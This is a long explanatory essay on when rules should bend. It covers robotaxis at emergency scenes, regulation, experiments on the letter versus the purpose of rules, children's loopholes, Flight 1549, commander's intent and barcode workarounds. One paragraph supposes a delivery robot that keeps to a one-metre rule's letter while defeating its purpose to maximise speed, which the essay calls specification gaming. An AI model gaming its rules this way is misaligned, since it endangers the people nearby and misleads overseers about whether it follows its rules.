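On 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) sent developers of driverless cars a letter about "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote that some cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones. He wrote that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'".

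Morrison called the problem a "functional insufficiency", a term safety engineers use when nothing has broken but the design isn't good enough for the situation. Koopman used the same term for the Cruise crash, in which Exponent had found no hardware failure or software fault.

The letter makes it harder for developers to excuse a failure by calling the situation unforeseen. Every city has fires, so a developer can be sure that its cars will meet them, even though nobody can say in advance where the hoses will lie or which lane the ambulance will need. Similarly, in the hospital corridor, the designers can't predict where people will stand during an evacuation, but they should expect one eventually.

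The incidents that Morrison listed may also need different repairs, though the letter does not separate them by type of failure. A car that drives through a line of flares has probably failed to recognise them, so better sensors would help. A car that stops in front of an ambulance may have recognised it and followed a rule to stop, in which case it needs a rule about where to stop or when to get out of the way.

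It also gives no count and names no company. The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* says the details point to Waymo, which has the largest robotaxi fleet in the country. The only figure is second-hand, from ZURB's *NHTSA to robotaxi makers*, which cites a TechCrunch investigation. The investigation found at least six cases in which first responders had to take control of a Waymo and move it, one during the response to a mass shooting.

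NHTSA said it would schedule meetings with developers by the end of July to hear their solutions, and would use its enforcement powers against those that left significant safety problems unsolved. Morrison noted that human drivers who obstruct emergency crews face fines and even jail. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) said it was unclear how the agency would punish a company for doing the same. NHTSA also said in the press release accompanying the letter (*Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*) that it had begun drafting safety guidance for developers and performance standards for automated vehicles.

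California had already written some more specific requirements. It adopted them on 28 April 2026, and the emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted new autonomous vehicle regulations*. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* says that companies must give first responders access to a manual override and a two-way link to the company with a 30-second response time. Local emergency officials can also issue "geofencing" directives, which mark off an area on the map, and companies must direct their fleets accordingly.

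The police can also now send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance when a car commits a moving violation and there is no driver to ticket. According to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's summary, the manufacturer then has 72 hours to respond, and companies must tell first responders how to remove one of their vehicles from the road.

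These emergency measures let people on the scene take charge, as do the procedures for freeing someone from an industrial robot. A geofencing directive can also apply to many cars at once, which could help in a blackout.

A 30-second response may be quick enough for a firefighter who finds a parked car across a hydrant, but it would have been too slow to stop the Cruise car's second movement, which lasted only about seven seconds. The link also depends on the people who answer it, and Markey (2026), a letter from a US senator to NHTSA, reported that companies' standards and qualifications for remote assistance staff vary widely.

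### What the incident record leaves out

The public learned about the Cruise dragging late, and partly by accident. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew of it before the company met regulators on 3 October. But the video Cruise showed journalists stopped before the dragging. According to Koopman, the company's first two written reports to NHTSA also left it out.

Quinn Emanuel did not find evidence that Cruise meant to deceive regulators. Staff played the full video for regulators, or tried to, but bad internet connections probably obscured it in several meetings, and nobody pointed out the dragging. Without the full video, the robotaxi would have appeared to brake hard and stop, and the dragging, which involved a badly chosen rule, would have been missing.

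The later reports have weaknesses too. Exponent relied on data from Cruise, and parts of its published analysis are redacted. Koopman advises readers to assume that both commissioned reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. The explanation for the blackout delays also comes from the company involved, Waymo. After the blackout, a commentary from Stanford CIS, a Stanford University centre that studies technology and law, urged Waymo to be much more forthcoming about its incidents.

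The record also leaves out successes. If a robotaxi correctly edges over a solid line to let an ambulance through, there is no crash to report and probably no video. A list of incidents is therefore poor evidence of how often driverless cars handle unforeseen situations well.

It also doesn't show whether people would have done better. A fair comparison for the blackout would need to include human drivers at the same dark junctions in the same hours, and Waymo's figure doesn't include them. Some human drivers probably blocked junctions that day too. The basis for comparison is stronger in the Cruise case, because Exponent considered what an attentive driver would have done after the impact, but that is an expert's judgement about a single crash. These incidents are good evidence of how rules can fail, but they can't establish how often that happens or whether it would happen less often with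 human drivers.

### When should a car be allowed to break a traffic rule?

The rules that failed in San Francisco were the companies' own. A separate question is whether developers should ever program a car to break a rule of the road. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which review the law and recommend reforms, put it to the public in a consultation that opened in November 2018. They asked about mounting the pavement, exceeding the speed limit within the tolerance that police currently accept, and "edging through" pedestrians, which could injure someone who did not move.

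The consultation drew 178 responses, which Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles* (2019) analyses. Not everyone answered every question.

| Proposed departure | Number who addressed the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mount the pavement to let an emergency vehicle pass | 124 | 70 expressly in favour |
| Mount the pavement to avoid a collision | 124 | 64 expressly in favour |
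| Mount the pavement to keep traffic moving | 124 | 46 in favour |
| Exceed the speed limit within the accepted tolerance | 123 | About 60 said never, and a similar number said sometimes |
| Edge through pedestrians | 125 | About 60 strongly against, and about 30 argued in favour |

The respondents were developers, lawyers, insurers, campaigners and others who chose to take part, so their arguments are more useful than the numbers, which are a poor measure of public opinion.

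Most supporters of letting automated vehicles mount the pavement thought that the vehicles should have the same options as human drivers. Opponents doubted that a car could judge the pavement quickly enough. Transport Systems Catapult, a British innovation centre, argued that swerving onto the pavement would very rarely be the best course on a road with a 30 mph limit. It added that a complete ban would let people walk on the pavement without worrying that a car might swerve into them. This is a case for following the rule strictly because doing so makes cars predictable, even if breaking it would occasionally prevent a crash.

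Some respondents would have allowed the manoeuvre only at very low speed, a limit that suits making room for an ambulance better than avoiding a collision. The Metropolitan Police thought that the car should always obey the law and that any deviation should be left to the "user-in-charge", a person in the vehicle who can take over. This does not work for a robotaxi with nobody on board who can drive.

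Respondents disagreed about what police tolerance for speeding means. Under police guidelines, officers generally don't act until a driver exceeds the limit by more than 10% plus 2 mph. The Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety argued that this margin reflects the accuracy of speed-measuring equipment and a decision to concentrate on serious offences, so it isn't permission to speed. Transport Systems Catapult feared that manufacturers would compete to use the whole margin, making its upper end the new limit.

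Transport Canada, however, pointed out that differences in speed between vehicles can contribute to collisions, so a car that keeps strictly to the limit while others drive faster may also create a risk. Motorists were more permissive than the respondents as a whole. The RAC, a motoring organisation, polled 2,201 people and found that 85% would let an automated vehicle exceed the limit, within the tolerance, for safety reasons, and 68% to keep traffic flowing.

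Respondents objected most strongly to cars edging through pedestrians, and one called the question "crazy". Charles Fox, who studies how automated vehicles and pedestrians negotiate for space, made the best argument for edging. If people know that a car will always give way, he argued, they will learn to step in front of it every time and it will never get anywhere. The car therefore needs a small but credible threat of some penalty for anyone who refuses to move.

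Fox's argument does not require the penalty to be an injury, and he allowed for other kinds. Apollo Vehicle Safety suggested increasingly strident alerts or even a spray of water. It also distinguished creeping forward to encourage people to move from deliberately letting the car touch them, which it thought would probably never be acceptable. Even creeping forward relies on the person in front being able to notice the car and get out of its way. DeafblindUK said that it would be acceptable only if the car's sensors could stop it before it touched someone who could not do so.

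In 2019, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission left these questions open and encouraged the government to consider a forum where developers and regulators could work out how road rules should apply to automated vehicles, including guidance on vague legal terms. A later UK government paper lists such a forum among the Commissions' recommendations.

Road traffic law often makes an exception for a driver with "reasonable cause", and the law firm Burges Salmon warned that applying this simple phrase involves very complicated decisions. A human driver makes such a decision on the spot and may have to defend it afterwards, whereas a developer has to make much of it in advance, for every car that will run the software.

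## How people judge whether a rule applies

A "reasonable cause" exception works only if drivers, police officers and courts broadly agree about which breaches it excuses. Psychologists and legal scholars have studied how ordinary people make such judgements, usually by describing someone in a situation where a rule might apply and asking whether that person broke it. In most of these experiments, the rule's wording and purpose both affect people's answers, but the wording matters more. Their relative influence changes when people are asked whether the person deserves blame.

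### Four visitors to a flat

In everyday life, someone who breaks the letter of a rule has usually defeated its purpose as well, so it is hard to tell which of the two other people are reacting to. Experimenters therefore write stories in which a character does one without the other. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, give the example of a flat with a "no shoes" rule meant to keep the floor clean. The story has four visitors, one for each combination of obeying or breaking the letter of the rule and serving or defeating its purpose.

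| | The floor stays clean | The floor gets dirty |
|---|---|---|
| The visitor wears shoes | Brand-new shoes (breaks the letter only) | Dirty boots (breaks both) |
| The visitor is barefoot | Clean feet (breaks neither) | Very dirty feet (breaks the purpose only) |

A no-shoes rule meant to keep floors clean is over-inclusive when it forbids clean new shoes and under-inclusive when it allows dirty bare feet. Similarly, a hospital robot required to stop near people would break its rule by edging past them to clear a fire exit, even though doing so serves the rule's purpose. If it stopped as required but blocked the fire door, it would defeat that purpose while following the rule.

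By testing all four combinations, researchers can measure the effects of the rule's letter and its purpose separately. In an invented example, people rate from 1 to 7 how far they agree that each visitor broke the rule. The average ratings are 6.5 for the boots, 5 for the new shoes, 3 for the dirty feet and 1.5 for the clean feet. The two visitors in shoes average 5.75 and the two barefoot visitors 2.25, so breaking the letter of the rule adds 3.5 points. The two who dirty the floor average 4.75 and the two who don't average 3.25, so defeating the purpose adds 1.5.

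Nunes and colleagues ran this design with 115 people and four rules, about shoes indoors, dogs in a restaurant, vehicles in a park and shooting wild animals. Each person judged all sixteen cases. The restaurant rule was meant to stop unruly pets from disturbing customers. A blind man's well-trained guide dog broke the rule's wording but not its purpose, while a badly behaved pet monkey did the reverse. The design therefore covers both moves that Schauer distinguished, narrowing a rule and stretching it.

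Both the letter and the purpose of a rule predicted people's verdicts, and language models given the same stories also responded to both. Some participants read stories from earlier research, and others read new stories written to match them case by case. The letter counted slightly less in the new stories, which Nunes and colleagues had not expected. The difference was small, but it is a reason not to treat the weight of the letter as fixed, since it may shift slightly with details such as whether a story features a monkey or a squawking parrot.

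### Breaking a rule and deserving blame

Some research seems to show that a rule's purpose matters more than its letter. Garcia, Chen and Gordon (2014), in *The letter versus the spirit of the law*, argue that breaking the perceived intention of a law explains judgements of culpability "above and beyond" breaking its letter. They put online participants in the role of the driver in traffic and parking cases and asked them separately whether the action was legal, whether it violated the law's intention and whether the driver should get a ticket.

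| What the driver did | Illegal | Violated the intention | Should get a ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drove at 57 mph where the limit was 55 | 75% | 40% | 0% |
| Drove at 87 mph on the same road | 90% | 100% | 88% |
| Parked across the line, on the side next to a wall | 87% | 52% | 52% |
| Parked across the line, into another space | 93% | 97% | 97% |
| Disabled driver, used a disabled space in a car without the required plate | 83% | 37% | 57% |
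| Driver without a disability, used the space in a car with the plate | 23% | 80% | 33% |

The speeding study had 81 participants, the double-parking study 61 and the disabled-parking study 60, and each person saw only one version. In both versions of the first two studies, the driver broke the letter of the law, so that cannot explain why so many more people wanted a ticket in one version than in the other. Garcia and colleagues acknowledge that the speeding result may simply reflect people's willingness to forgive small breaches, such as driving two miles an hour over the limit. The double-parking photographs are less open to this explanation, because the car is over the line in both and only the neighbouring space differs.

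Of the three studies, only the disabled-parking study directly compares breaking the letter of a rule with breaking its purpose, and its results are less favourable to the general claim. Most participants thought the disabled driver had respected the law's intention, yet more than half would still have given that driver a ticket. Only a third would have ticketed the driver who took a disabled space without needing it. Garcia and colleagues fairly stress that a third is a lot for someone who has broken no law. Still, more people would punish the breach of the letter, although the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

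Hannikainen (2022), in *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism*, reports a clearer preference for the letter of a rule in a much larger project, with 5,794 participants including those in the follow-up studies. In a survey experiment in 15 countries, people mostly relied on the letter of a rule over its spirit when deciding which behaviour violated it. The strength of this tendency varied markedly between countries.

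Much of the disagreement disappears once the question of whether someone broke a rule is separated from the question of whether they are to blame. *Skirting the Sacred* (Parece, Bridgers and colleagues, 2023) summarises results from Hannikainen in which participants answered both. They said that people who broke only the letter of a rule had violated it but were blameless, and that people who broke only its purpose had complied with it but were blameworthy. The same people can therefore favour the letter or the purpose, depending on which question they are asked.

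Garcia's question about tickets falls between the two. A ticket is the official consequence of breaking a rule, but asking whether someone "should" get one also invites an opinion about whether they deserve it. This may be why the disabled-parking results look mixed.

The distinction between breaking a rule and acting wrongly is also useful in the case of the robot in the corridor. A nurse might say, without contradicting herself, that the robot broke its rule when it moved off and that it did the right thing. A hospital that asks staff only whether the robot followed its rules would not learn that she approved of what it did. These studies don't address whether people are as lenient with robots as they are with other people.

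### Whose purpose counts?

Aristotle advised that when a law does not fit a case, people should supply what the lawgiver would have added. It is difficult to tell from ordinary experiments whether people do this or follow their own moral views, because the rules in the stories have decent aims that most readers share. In *Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations*, Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues separated the two by attributing the same rules to rule-makers with bad aims.

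One rule restricted the control room of a nuclear power plant to trained personnel. Its purpose was to prevent accidents in the benign version and to hide inhumane research on radiation exposure in the other. In the second version, a human rights activist completed the training and went in, following the letter of the rule but defeating its purpose. The man running the research would certainly have added a clause to keep her out, so anyone judging by what he would have wanted ought to say that she broke the rule.

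The participants, 127 students on an introductory law course in Ireland, mostly did not reason this way. Whether someone had violated the rule's literal wording affected their verdicts most. On a seven-point scale, violating a good purpose raised their agreement that the person had broken the rule by about 2 points, while violating a bad purpose raised it by only 0.35, which could have been chance. The students' disapproval of what each person had done statistically accounted for this difference.

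Flanagan and colleagues conclude that people depart from a rule's literal wording more because of moral judgement than deference to the rule-maker. The randomised comparison of good and bad purposes provides fairly strong evidence. The role of disapproval is less certain, because the students rated their disapproval after giving their verdicts and may have adjusted the ratings to match. Flanagan and colleagues report that Struchiner and colleagues had earlier found a similar correlation between verdicts and blame, but a correlation can't show which comes first.

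If the conclusion is right, people fill the gaps in a rule with a purpose they can endorse, which may differ from its author's, so they don't quite follow Aristotle. This makes little difference for the robot's stop rule, since nobody objects to keeping people from being hit. It could matter for a rule that staff dislike, such as one keeping the robot out of a ward to save the hospital an insurance premium. Even if the robot had the managers' exact reason for that rule, it could not infer from it how the nurses will want the rule applied.

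This may also be why countries differ. Hannikainen attributes the variation to how strongly people's moral appraisals influenced their judgements of whether someone had broken a rule. Legal experts were more inclined than laypeople to set those appraisals aside, so they kept closer to the rule's text.

### When people have to match one another

Someone judging a case alone can weigh a rule's purpose as she likes, but if her verdict has to agree with another person's, she must also consider how that person will weigh it. Hannikainen tested this with a two-player game in which players had an incentive to coordinate but could not communicate. Under these conditions, they kept more closely to the literal meaning of the rules.

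Hannikainen explains this by describing literal meaning as a focal point, an answer each player can expect the other to find. In the flat, one player might think brand-new shoes are harmless while another worries about dust from the shop, but both can see that they are shoes. The literal answer may not be the one either player would have given alone, but it is the easiest to agree on without talking.

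This experimental result supports the view that people value rules partly because rules make others predictable. It also helps explain why a group might keep to a rule that most members think is wrong for the case at hand. When the porter and the robot meet in the corridor, they have much the same problem as the two players.

The parallel is limited because the players, unlike members of a team, could not signal a change of plan. The game therefore supports following a rule literally mainly where a robot has no good way to announce that it will deviate. The game also measured judgments about whether somebody broke a rule, and agreeing on those is easier than moving around one another in a crowded passage.

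### Jumping the queue

In the experiments described so far, people judged whether somebody had broken a rule or deserved a penalty. A related question is whether it is acceptable to break a rule that plainly applies. Awad, Levine and colleagues studied this in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022), using the norm against jumping a queue. This norm is a good choice because nearly everyone knows it, hardly anyone has read it anywhere, and people accept many kinds of exceptions without having learned a list of them.

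The researchers recruited 407 people online and kept the 301 who passed an attention check. Each person read about one of three queues, at a deli, at a bathroom or at airport security. The 25 reasons for jumping the queue included a dropped soup spoon, a refill of tap water, a diabetic's urgent need for sugar and a flight leaving in 20 minutes. For each reason, participants answered yes or no to letting the person go ahead. They also rated how much better or worse off jumping the queue would leave that person, the people at the front, middle and back, and everyone in line combined.

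Awad and colleagues also asked how much better or worse off people who come to the deli would be if everyone in that situation jumped the queue, a way of thinking they call universalisation. Letting one customer go ahead to fetch a clean spoon delays the others by a few seconds, and so does letting everyone who drops a spoon do the same, because few people drop one. Letting one customer go ahead to buy a soda might also delay the others by only a few seconds, but if everyone who wanted a soda went to the front, the queue would stop working.

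Participants' approval of queue-jumping varied by degrees from one case to the next and did not follow a simple rule. "No queue-jumping" would have meant refusing everyone. A slightly better rule would let people through if they did not want the main service the others were waiting for. That rule would admit the customer with the dropped spoon but turn away the diabetic, who is there to buy food, and it could not account for the differences in how strongly participants approved.

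On every rating, the worse participants thought the consequences would be, the less willing they were to let someone through. The universalisation question correlated most strongly with permission, ahead of the questions about how the particular people in the queue would fare.

Awad and colleagues interpret these results by proposing that people can reach a verdict in three ways. They can apply the rule as it stands. They can weigh the outcomes, as when someone pushes a stranger out of the way of a train despite the rule against hitting people. Or they can ask what the people the rule protects would agree to. Taking coffee grounds from a colleague's desk breaks the rule against stealing, but it may be acceptable if she would consent, perhaps because she expects to run out herself one day. Universalisation belongs to this third way, since an exception that everyone could use gives no one a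 special privilege.

The evidence for the third route is suggestive but indirect. Awad and colleagues asked participants how well off the people in the queue would be under a general policy, not whether those people would agree to it. This is also a question about outcomes, but for more people. Participants might also have decided first and then chosen ratings to fit. The researchers varied the order of the questions and found no effect on the verdicts in any of the 25 cases. Answering the rating questions first therefore did not change the verdicts, but this doesn't show how participants reached them.

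The three routes would guide the corridor robot differently. Applying the rule means staying where it is. Weighing outcomes means comparing the risk of bumping someone with the delay to everybody behind it. The third route means asking whether the people beside it would accept a slow move towards the wall, and what would happen if every robot in the building made the same move. A designer who had asked that last question about "stop beside the nearest wall" would have foreseen the barrier of eight robots in the lobby.

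### Children and loopholes

Children learn early that breaking only the letter of a rule is less serious than breaking both its letter and its purpose. *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning* (Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman, 2021) summarises a 2019 study by Bregant, Wellbery and Shaw of children between four and ten. The older the children were, the more likely they were to say that someone who had respected a rule's spirit should be treated more leniently. Parece and colleagues give the age range as four to nine. Under either range, the ability develops over several years, after children have already learned many rules.

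At around the same time, children learn to do the reverse by finding loopholes, interpretations that fit a person's words but defeat what the person wanted. Bridgers and colleagues give the example of a mother who tells her daughter that she doesn't want to see anything on the floor when she comes back. The girl heaps all her toys on the bed, where she can keep playing with them.

In a survey, 260 American parents with 425 children between them said that 60% of the children used loopholes or had once done so. Parents whose children had stopped typically remembered the behavior starting at five or six, peaking at seven or eight and fading at nine or ten. These ages are approximate because they rest on parents' memories of only 62 children. The parents also gave convincing examples. One child who was told to do some reading read a single sentence, and another who was told to stop jumping on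 "that couch" moved to a different couch.

Children seem to use loopholes because doing so gets them into less trouble than refusing. Bridgers and colleagues asked 55 adults to read stories in which a child obeyed a parent, defied the parent or found a loophole. The adults expected the loophole to bring less trouble than defiance and to amuse the parent more. In a pilot with 20 children aged four to ten, the children also expected loopholes to bring less trouble. The older children seemed to draw a sharper distinction, but with only ten children in each age group, the evidence is weak. One child explained the loophole by saying, "It is doing what her mom said but not exactly what her mom meant".

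People do not always judge loopholes more leniently than open defiance. Parece and colleagues gave 360 adults stories about other adults. Half read about trivial matters and half about moral wrongs. In a trivial story, a housemate says "no bouncing balls in the kitchen" and Omar takes his ball to the living room. In a moral one, Finn steals a package from a neighbour's porch, and when a friend tells him to put it back, he does so and takes a different one. In the trivial stories, participants expected loopholes to cause about 1.1 points less trouble than defiance on a scale from 0 to 10. In the moral stories, they expected both to cause about the same amount of trouble, and they no longer found loopholes funnier. A second study, with 150 participants, compared moral loopholes with defiance directly and did not find that the loopholes were worse.

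Loopholes matter to robot design because an agent can understand a rule's purpose without respecting it. In the example of the girl and her toys, the girl knew what her mother meant and used that knowledge to choose an interpretation that got round it. Bridgers and colleagues think that loopholes arise when someone has conflicting goals but is under pressure to cooperate. A team's Basic Compact addresses such cases by adding a commitment to respect the rule's purpose.

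A machine can keep to the letter of a rule and defeat its purpose without any understanding. If its software rewards fast deliveries, a robot with the one-metre rule might learn to pass everyone at full speed at a distance of 1.01 metres. Parece and colleagues note that artificial intelligence researchers call this sort of behaviour "specification gaming". People in the corridor could not easily tell whether the robot had misjudged the rule or exploited it.

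### Quick decisions and written stories

People in an evacuation have to decide quickly, but few of these experiments put participants under time pressure. Flanagan and colleagues did in two of their six experiments, making some participants judge quickly and others wait before judging. The hurried participants departed further from the rule's literal wording than those who had to wait.

Awad and colleagues' account suggests the opposite. They associate rule-following with fast, automatic thinking and flexibility with slower deliberation, although they say more research is needed to be certain that universalisation is slow. The two positions may be compatible. Awad and colleagues did not time their participants, and they asked when it is acceptable to break a rule, while Flanagan and colleagues asked whether someone had broken one. A fast moral reaction to the person in the story could influence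 answers to the second question without careful weighing of outcomes.

Flanagan and colleagues expect that in front-line work such as policing, where there is little time for reflection, how a rule is applied will depend heavily on the moral values of the person applying it. If so, two nurses hurrying through a hospital evacuation could read the same rule differently, and a robot that had learned from one of them might surprise the other.

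Answering under time pressure at a screen is still very different from acting in an evacuation. Nearly all the participants read short written stories and answered as observers, with nothing to lose if they were wrong. Garcia and colleagues came closest to a real emergency by showing people a news video about a homeowner who had shot dead a confused elderly man outside his house. The 40 participants whose answers they analysed blamed the homeowner more if they thought he had violated the intention of the self-defence law, but they were judging an event that was already over.

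The stories also usually give participants the rule's purpose and the relevant facts, so they know, for example, that the shoes are new and the dog is well trained. Someone in a smoky corridor, by contrast, may not know why the robot has stopped or whether it is about to move, and she could be hurt if she guesses wrong.

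## How working teams adapt rules, and when adapting fails

Pilots, soldiers, nurses and mechanics work under written procedures, and they can hurt someone or die if they misjudge whether a procedure fits the situation. Researchers who watch them at work find that they often change procedures. Some of these changes have saved lives, while others have removed the protection the procedure gave.

### Plans as resources for action

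In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), the anthropologist Lucy Suchman argued that people have to interpret instructions in light of actions and circumstances that the instructions never fully specify. On her account, a plan is a resource that people use, together with what they can see and already know, to organise their actions, but it can't settle every step.

In *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*, the safety researcher Dekker (2003) gives the example of the checklist that airline pilots go through before landing. Most of its items, such as lowering the landing gear and setting the flaps, are mechanical, and Dekker sees no technical reason why a computer could not do them. Yet when he wrote, no airliner had a fully automated version, because approaches to a runway differ in timing, workload and priorities, and somebody has to judge when to do each item.

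The rival view is that a procedure is the safest known way to do a job, and that safety comes from following it. Dekker cites a study for an aircraft manufacturer that named pilots' deviation from basic procedure as a primary factor in almost 100 accidents. He objects that safe flights may contain about as many deviations, which a study of accidents alone can't show.

Measuring how often people deviate from procedures when nothing goes wrong requires observing ordinary work. For *Towards a Worker-Centered Framework for Categorizing Procedural Adaptations*, Ashraf, Peres and Sasangohar (2026) recorded fourteen experienced operators at a petrochemical plant in the southern United States. The operators wore cameras on their hard hats while they filled rail cars and trucks with chemicals. The researchers then compared the video with the written procedures, 1,422 steps in all. The operators completed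 every task but departed from the procedures on 32.9% of the steps. They did about 15% of the steps out of order, did about 10% by another method, and skipped or added about 8%.

Safety researchers describe the difference between a procedure and what people actually do as the gap between work as imagined and work as done. Ashraf and colleagues sort these differences into routine habits ("that's just how we do it"), changes that save effort, and extra safety checks, where people are stricter than the procedure requires.

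Every task succeeded, but the study covered only 40 procedures, so a shortcut that causes a spill once in a thousand runs would probably have looked harmless. It was also hard to tell whether an operator had followed a step. Three trained coders, who had both the video and the written procedure, initially agreed on only 75% of the steps and settled the rest by discussion.

### US Airways Flight 1549

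On 15 January 2009, an Airbus A320 hit a flock of birds just after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The captain landed it on the Hudson River. All 155 people on board got out, five of them with serious injuries, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010).

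According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airbus SAS A320-214*, the captain called out the failure of both engines, turned on the engine ignition and started the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that supplies electricity. He then took over the controls and told the first officer to get out the handbook and run the checklist for a loss of thrust in both engines. He took over about 12 seconds after the birds hit and called for the checklist five seconds later, according to SKYbrary's *A320, vicinity LaGuardia New York USA, 2009*.

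The checklist had three parts, and the first officer began the first. Restarting the engines required a certain airspeed, which an aircraft without thrust can gain only by diving. The aircraft had never climbed above about 3,060 feet, and both pilots realised that they were too low to reach that speed. The checklist suited a failure at a much greater height, where the pilots would have had far more time.

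FAA's *US Airways Flight 1549 Accident Board Findings* (2025) reports that investigators concluded the Engine Dual Failure checklist "did not fully apply" but was the closest match in the handbook, and that the crew followed the airline's procedures in choosing it. The crew had no checklist for a double engine failure at low altitude. The investigators thought the crew would have been more likely to finish such a checklist if one had been available.

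The crew's clearest departure from the written order was that the captain started the power unit before they opened the checklist. The crew could not complete the checklist, but the investigators credited the captain with this step, which secured the electricity supply and the automatic protections that help keep the aircraft from stalling. A pilot who knows what the power unit is for can see why it is worth starting at once, wherever it appears on the checklist.

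The crew of Flight 1549 broke very few rules, although people often tell the story as a triumph of judgement over rules. They used the handbook for as long as it helped. The captain chose the river because he judged he could not reach an airport, and the investigators agreed that ditching gave everyone the best chance of surviving. His choice of flap setting came from experience and fitted the little guidance that existed. The investigators also praised the crew's teamwork.

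The crew's adaptation had drawbacks, and luck helped. The captain struggled to hold his intended speed, partly because of stress and an excessive workload, and this contributed to a hard touchdown that damaged the fuselage. The crew lost valuable time trying to restart engines that could not be restarted, because nothing in the cockpit showed how bad the damage was. The aircraft happened to carry equipment for long flights over water, which this flight did not require, including slide-rafts that about 64 people used.

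Afterwards, NTSB (2010) recommended that manufacturers write a checklist for double engine failure at low altitude and that airlines adopt it. In its findings, the board also favoured training pilots for this emergency, so that they could practise critical thinking and deciding which tasks to drop. Writing the missing checklist made sense because this kind of failure was no longer unforeseen, and a crew with so little time shouldn't have to work out everything for itself.

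### Commander's intent

The two pilots sat side by side and could see the same instruments, but Army officers often have to adapt a plan when the person who wrote it is out of reach. To prepare for this, the US Army includes a statement of the commander's intent in its orders. The statement gives the purpose of the operation and the result the commander wants, so that subordinates know what to aim for when the plan no longer applies.

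Lawrence Shattuck, an army officer who taught at the US Military Academy, tested how well this works. He reported the study in the army journal *Military Review* (2000) and, with the researcher David Woods, in the book chapter *Communication of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems* (2000).

Four active battalions took part, each with four company commanders. Each battalion commander received the same kind of order from above, to defend an area and be ready to counterattack. He had a week to turn it into an order for his companies, including a statement of intent. The company commanders then had a week to write their own orders and brief them back to him. They believed the exercise was simply practice in writing orders.

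Shattuck then gave each company commander two unexpected situation reports. In one, something blocked the company from completing its mission, but the company could still serve the battalion commander's larger aim. In the other, the company had completed its mission easily and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commander first said what he would expect each company to do. The company commanders reasoned aloud on video about what they would do, and the battalion commander judged whether their answers matched his intent.

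Sixteen company commanders each responded to two reports, giving 32 episodes. The battalion commanders counted 17 of the responses (53%) as matches. In three of those, the company commander had misread the situation and chose the right action by coincidence. In another three, the action differed substantially from the expected one, but the battalion commander accepted it because the officer was thinking "along the right lines". Without these six, 11 of the 32 responses (34%) matched.

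The officers whose responses matched their commander's intent first worked out where the friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the order and its statement of intent, and recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring companies before acting. The other officers generally did not mention the intent.

They also made other mistakes. One decided to move his company when there wasn't time, so the enemy would have caught it from the side. A few would not act until they had more information. Some had received news of enemy units but didn't consider it when assessing the battle. Others kept rigidly to their assigned mission when a major event nearby put the battalion's larger aim at risk. In some cases, the two commanders meant different things by standard military terms. A subordinate who defines "delay" differently from his commander can follow an order faithfully and still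 do the wrong thing.

The 34% figure measures agreement with a superior, not success. Nobody fought the battle, so some of the officers who disagreed with their battalion commander may have had the better idea. The study also had no comparison group working without a statement of intent, so it can't show how much the statements helped. Agreement still matters in itself when neighbouring companies base their plans on what they expect each other to do.

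The way commanders write these statements may explain part of the result. Shattuck describes a brigade commander who was proud of the statement of intent he had spent a long time writing. Most of it told each unit how to do its job. When a subordinate asked for clarification, the commander replied with some frustration that the unit had to get its task right or another force could not get through. Shattuck thought this reply was arguably clearer than the written statement.

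Shattuck and Woods explain that a detailed method gives the subordinate only one path to the goal, with no alternative if something unexpected blocks it. A good statement of intent defines a solution space, the range of acceptable solutions, and leaves the subordinate free to choose within it.

Giving subordinates a goal and complete freedom also has dangers. In Israel's 1956 Sinai campaign, General Moshe Dayan gave his brigade commanders great independence and kept little control once fighting began. Once, an entire brigade watched while two others fought to capture an objective. Each commander knew the aim, but nobody coordinated their movements.

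Shattuck proposed training in which a unit repeats the experiment with its own real orders. The unit's second-in-command invents three to five situations in which the mission has become impossible, or has succeeded unexpectedly, but the commander's intent still holds. The commander and each subordinate separately reason aloud on video about what they would do. They then watch the recordings together and look for differences in how they reasoned, even where they chose the same action. This would show when their choices had matched only by coincidence. Shattuck also advised commanders to explain how they reach their decisions in everyday work, so that subordinates learn to think similarly.

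He expected dramatic improvement, although his main evidence was that the four battalion commanders had found the exercise worthwhile. Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani (2014) tried a similar idea in *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion*, using a folding card that guides a company commander through "what if" questions. In a trial with 166 soldiers in 49 teams, they reported that using the card for two hours improved the teams' shared interpretation of the commander's intent. This is encouraging, but agreement reached in a discussion may not hold in a real emergency.

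How long two officers had worked together, from one week to 21 months, showed no clear link with how well their responses matched. With only sixteen company commanders, the study could easily have missed a link. Still, designers should be cautious about expecting a robot to learn its team's intentions just from time spent with the team. The study also suggests that adding a sentence of purpose to a robot's rules will not help much, because the company commanders had a whole statement of intent and, by the stricter count, most of their responses still did not match.

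### Getting round the barcode scanner

Hospital staff also adapt procedures, but the evidence there is less favorable. A nurse giving a drug must get the patient, drug, dose, route into the body and time right. Many hospitals use barcode systems to help. The nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug's label, and the system checks them against the electronic record.

Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied how hospital staff get round barcode checks. They watched nurses, interviewed staff and examined records of system overrides, and found 15 types of workaround and 31 types of cause. Many of the causes were mundane, such as drugs with no barcode, unreadable labels and having to wake a sleeping patient to scan a wristband. The researchers blamed most workarounds on poorly designed processes and urged hospitals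 to make following the procedure easier than avoiding it.

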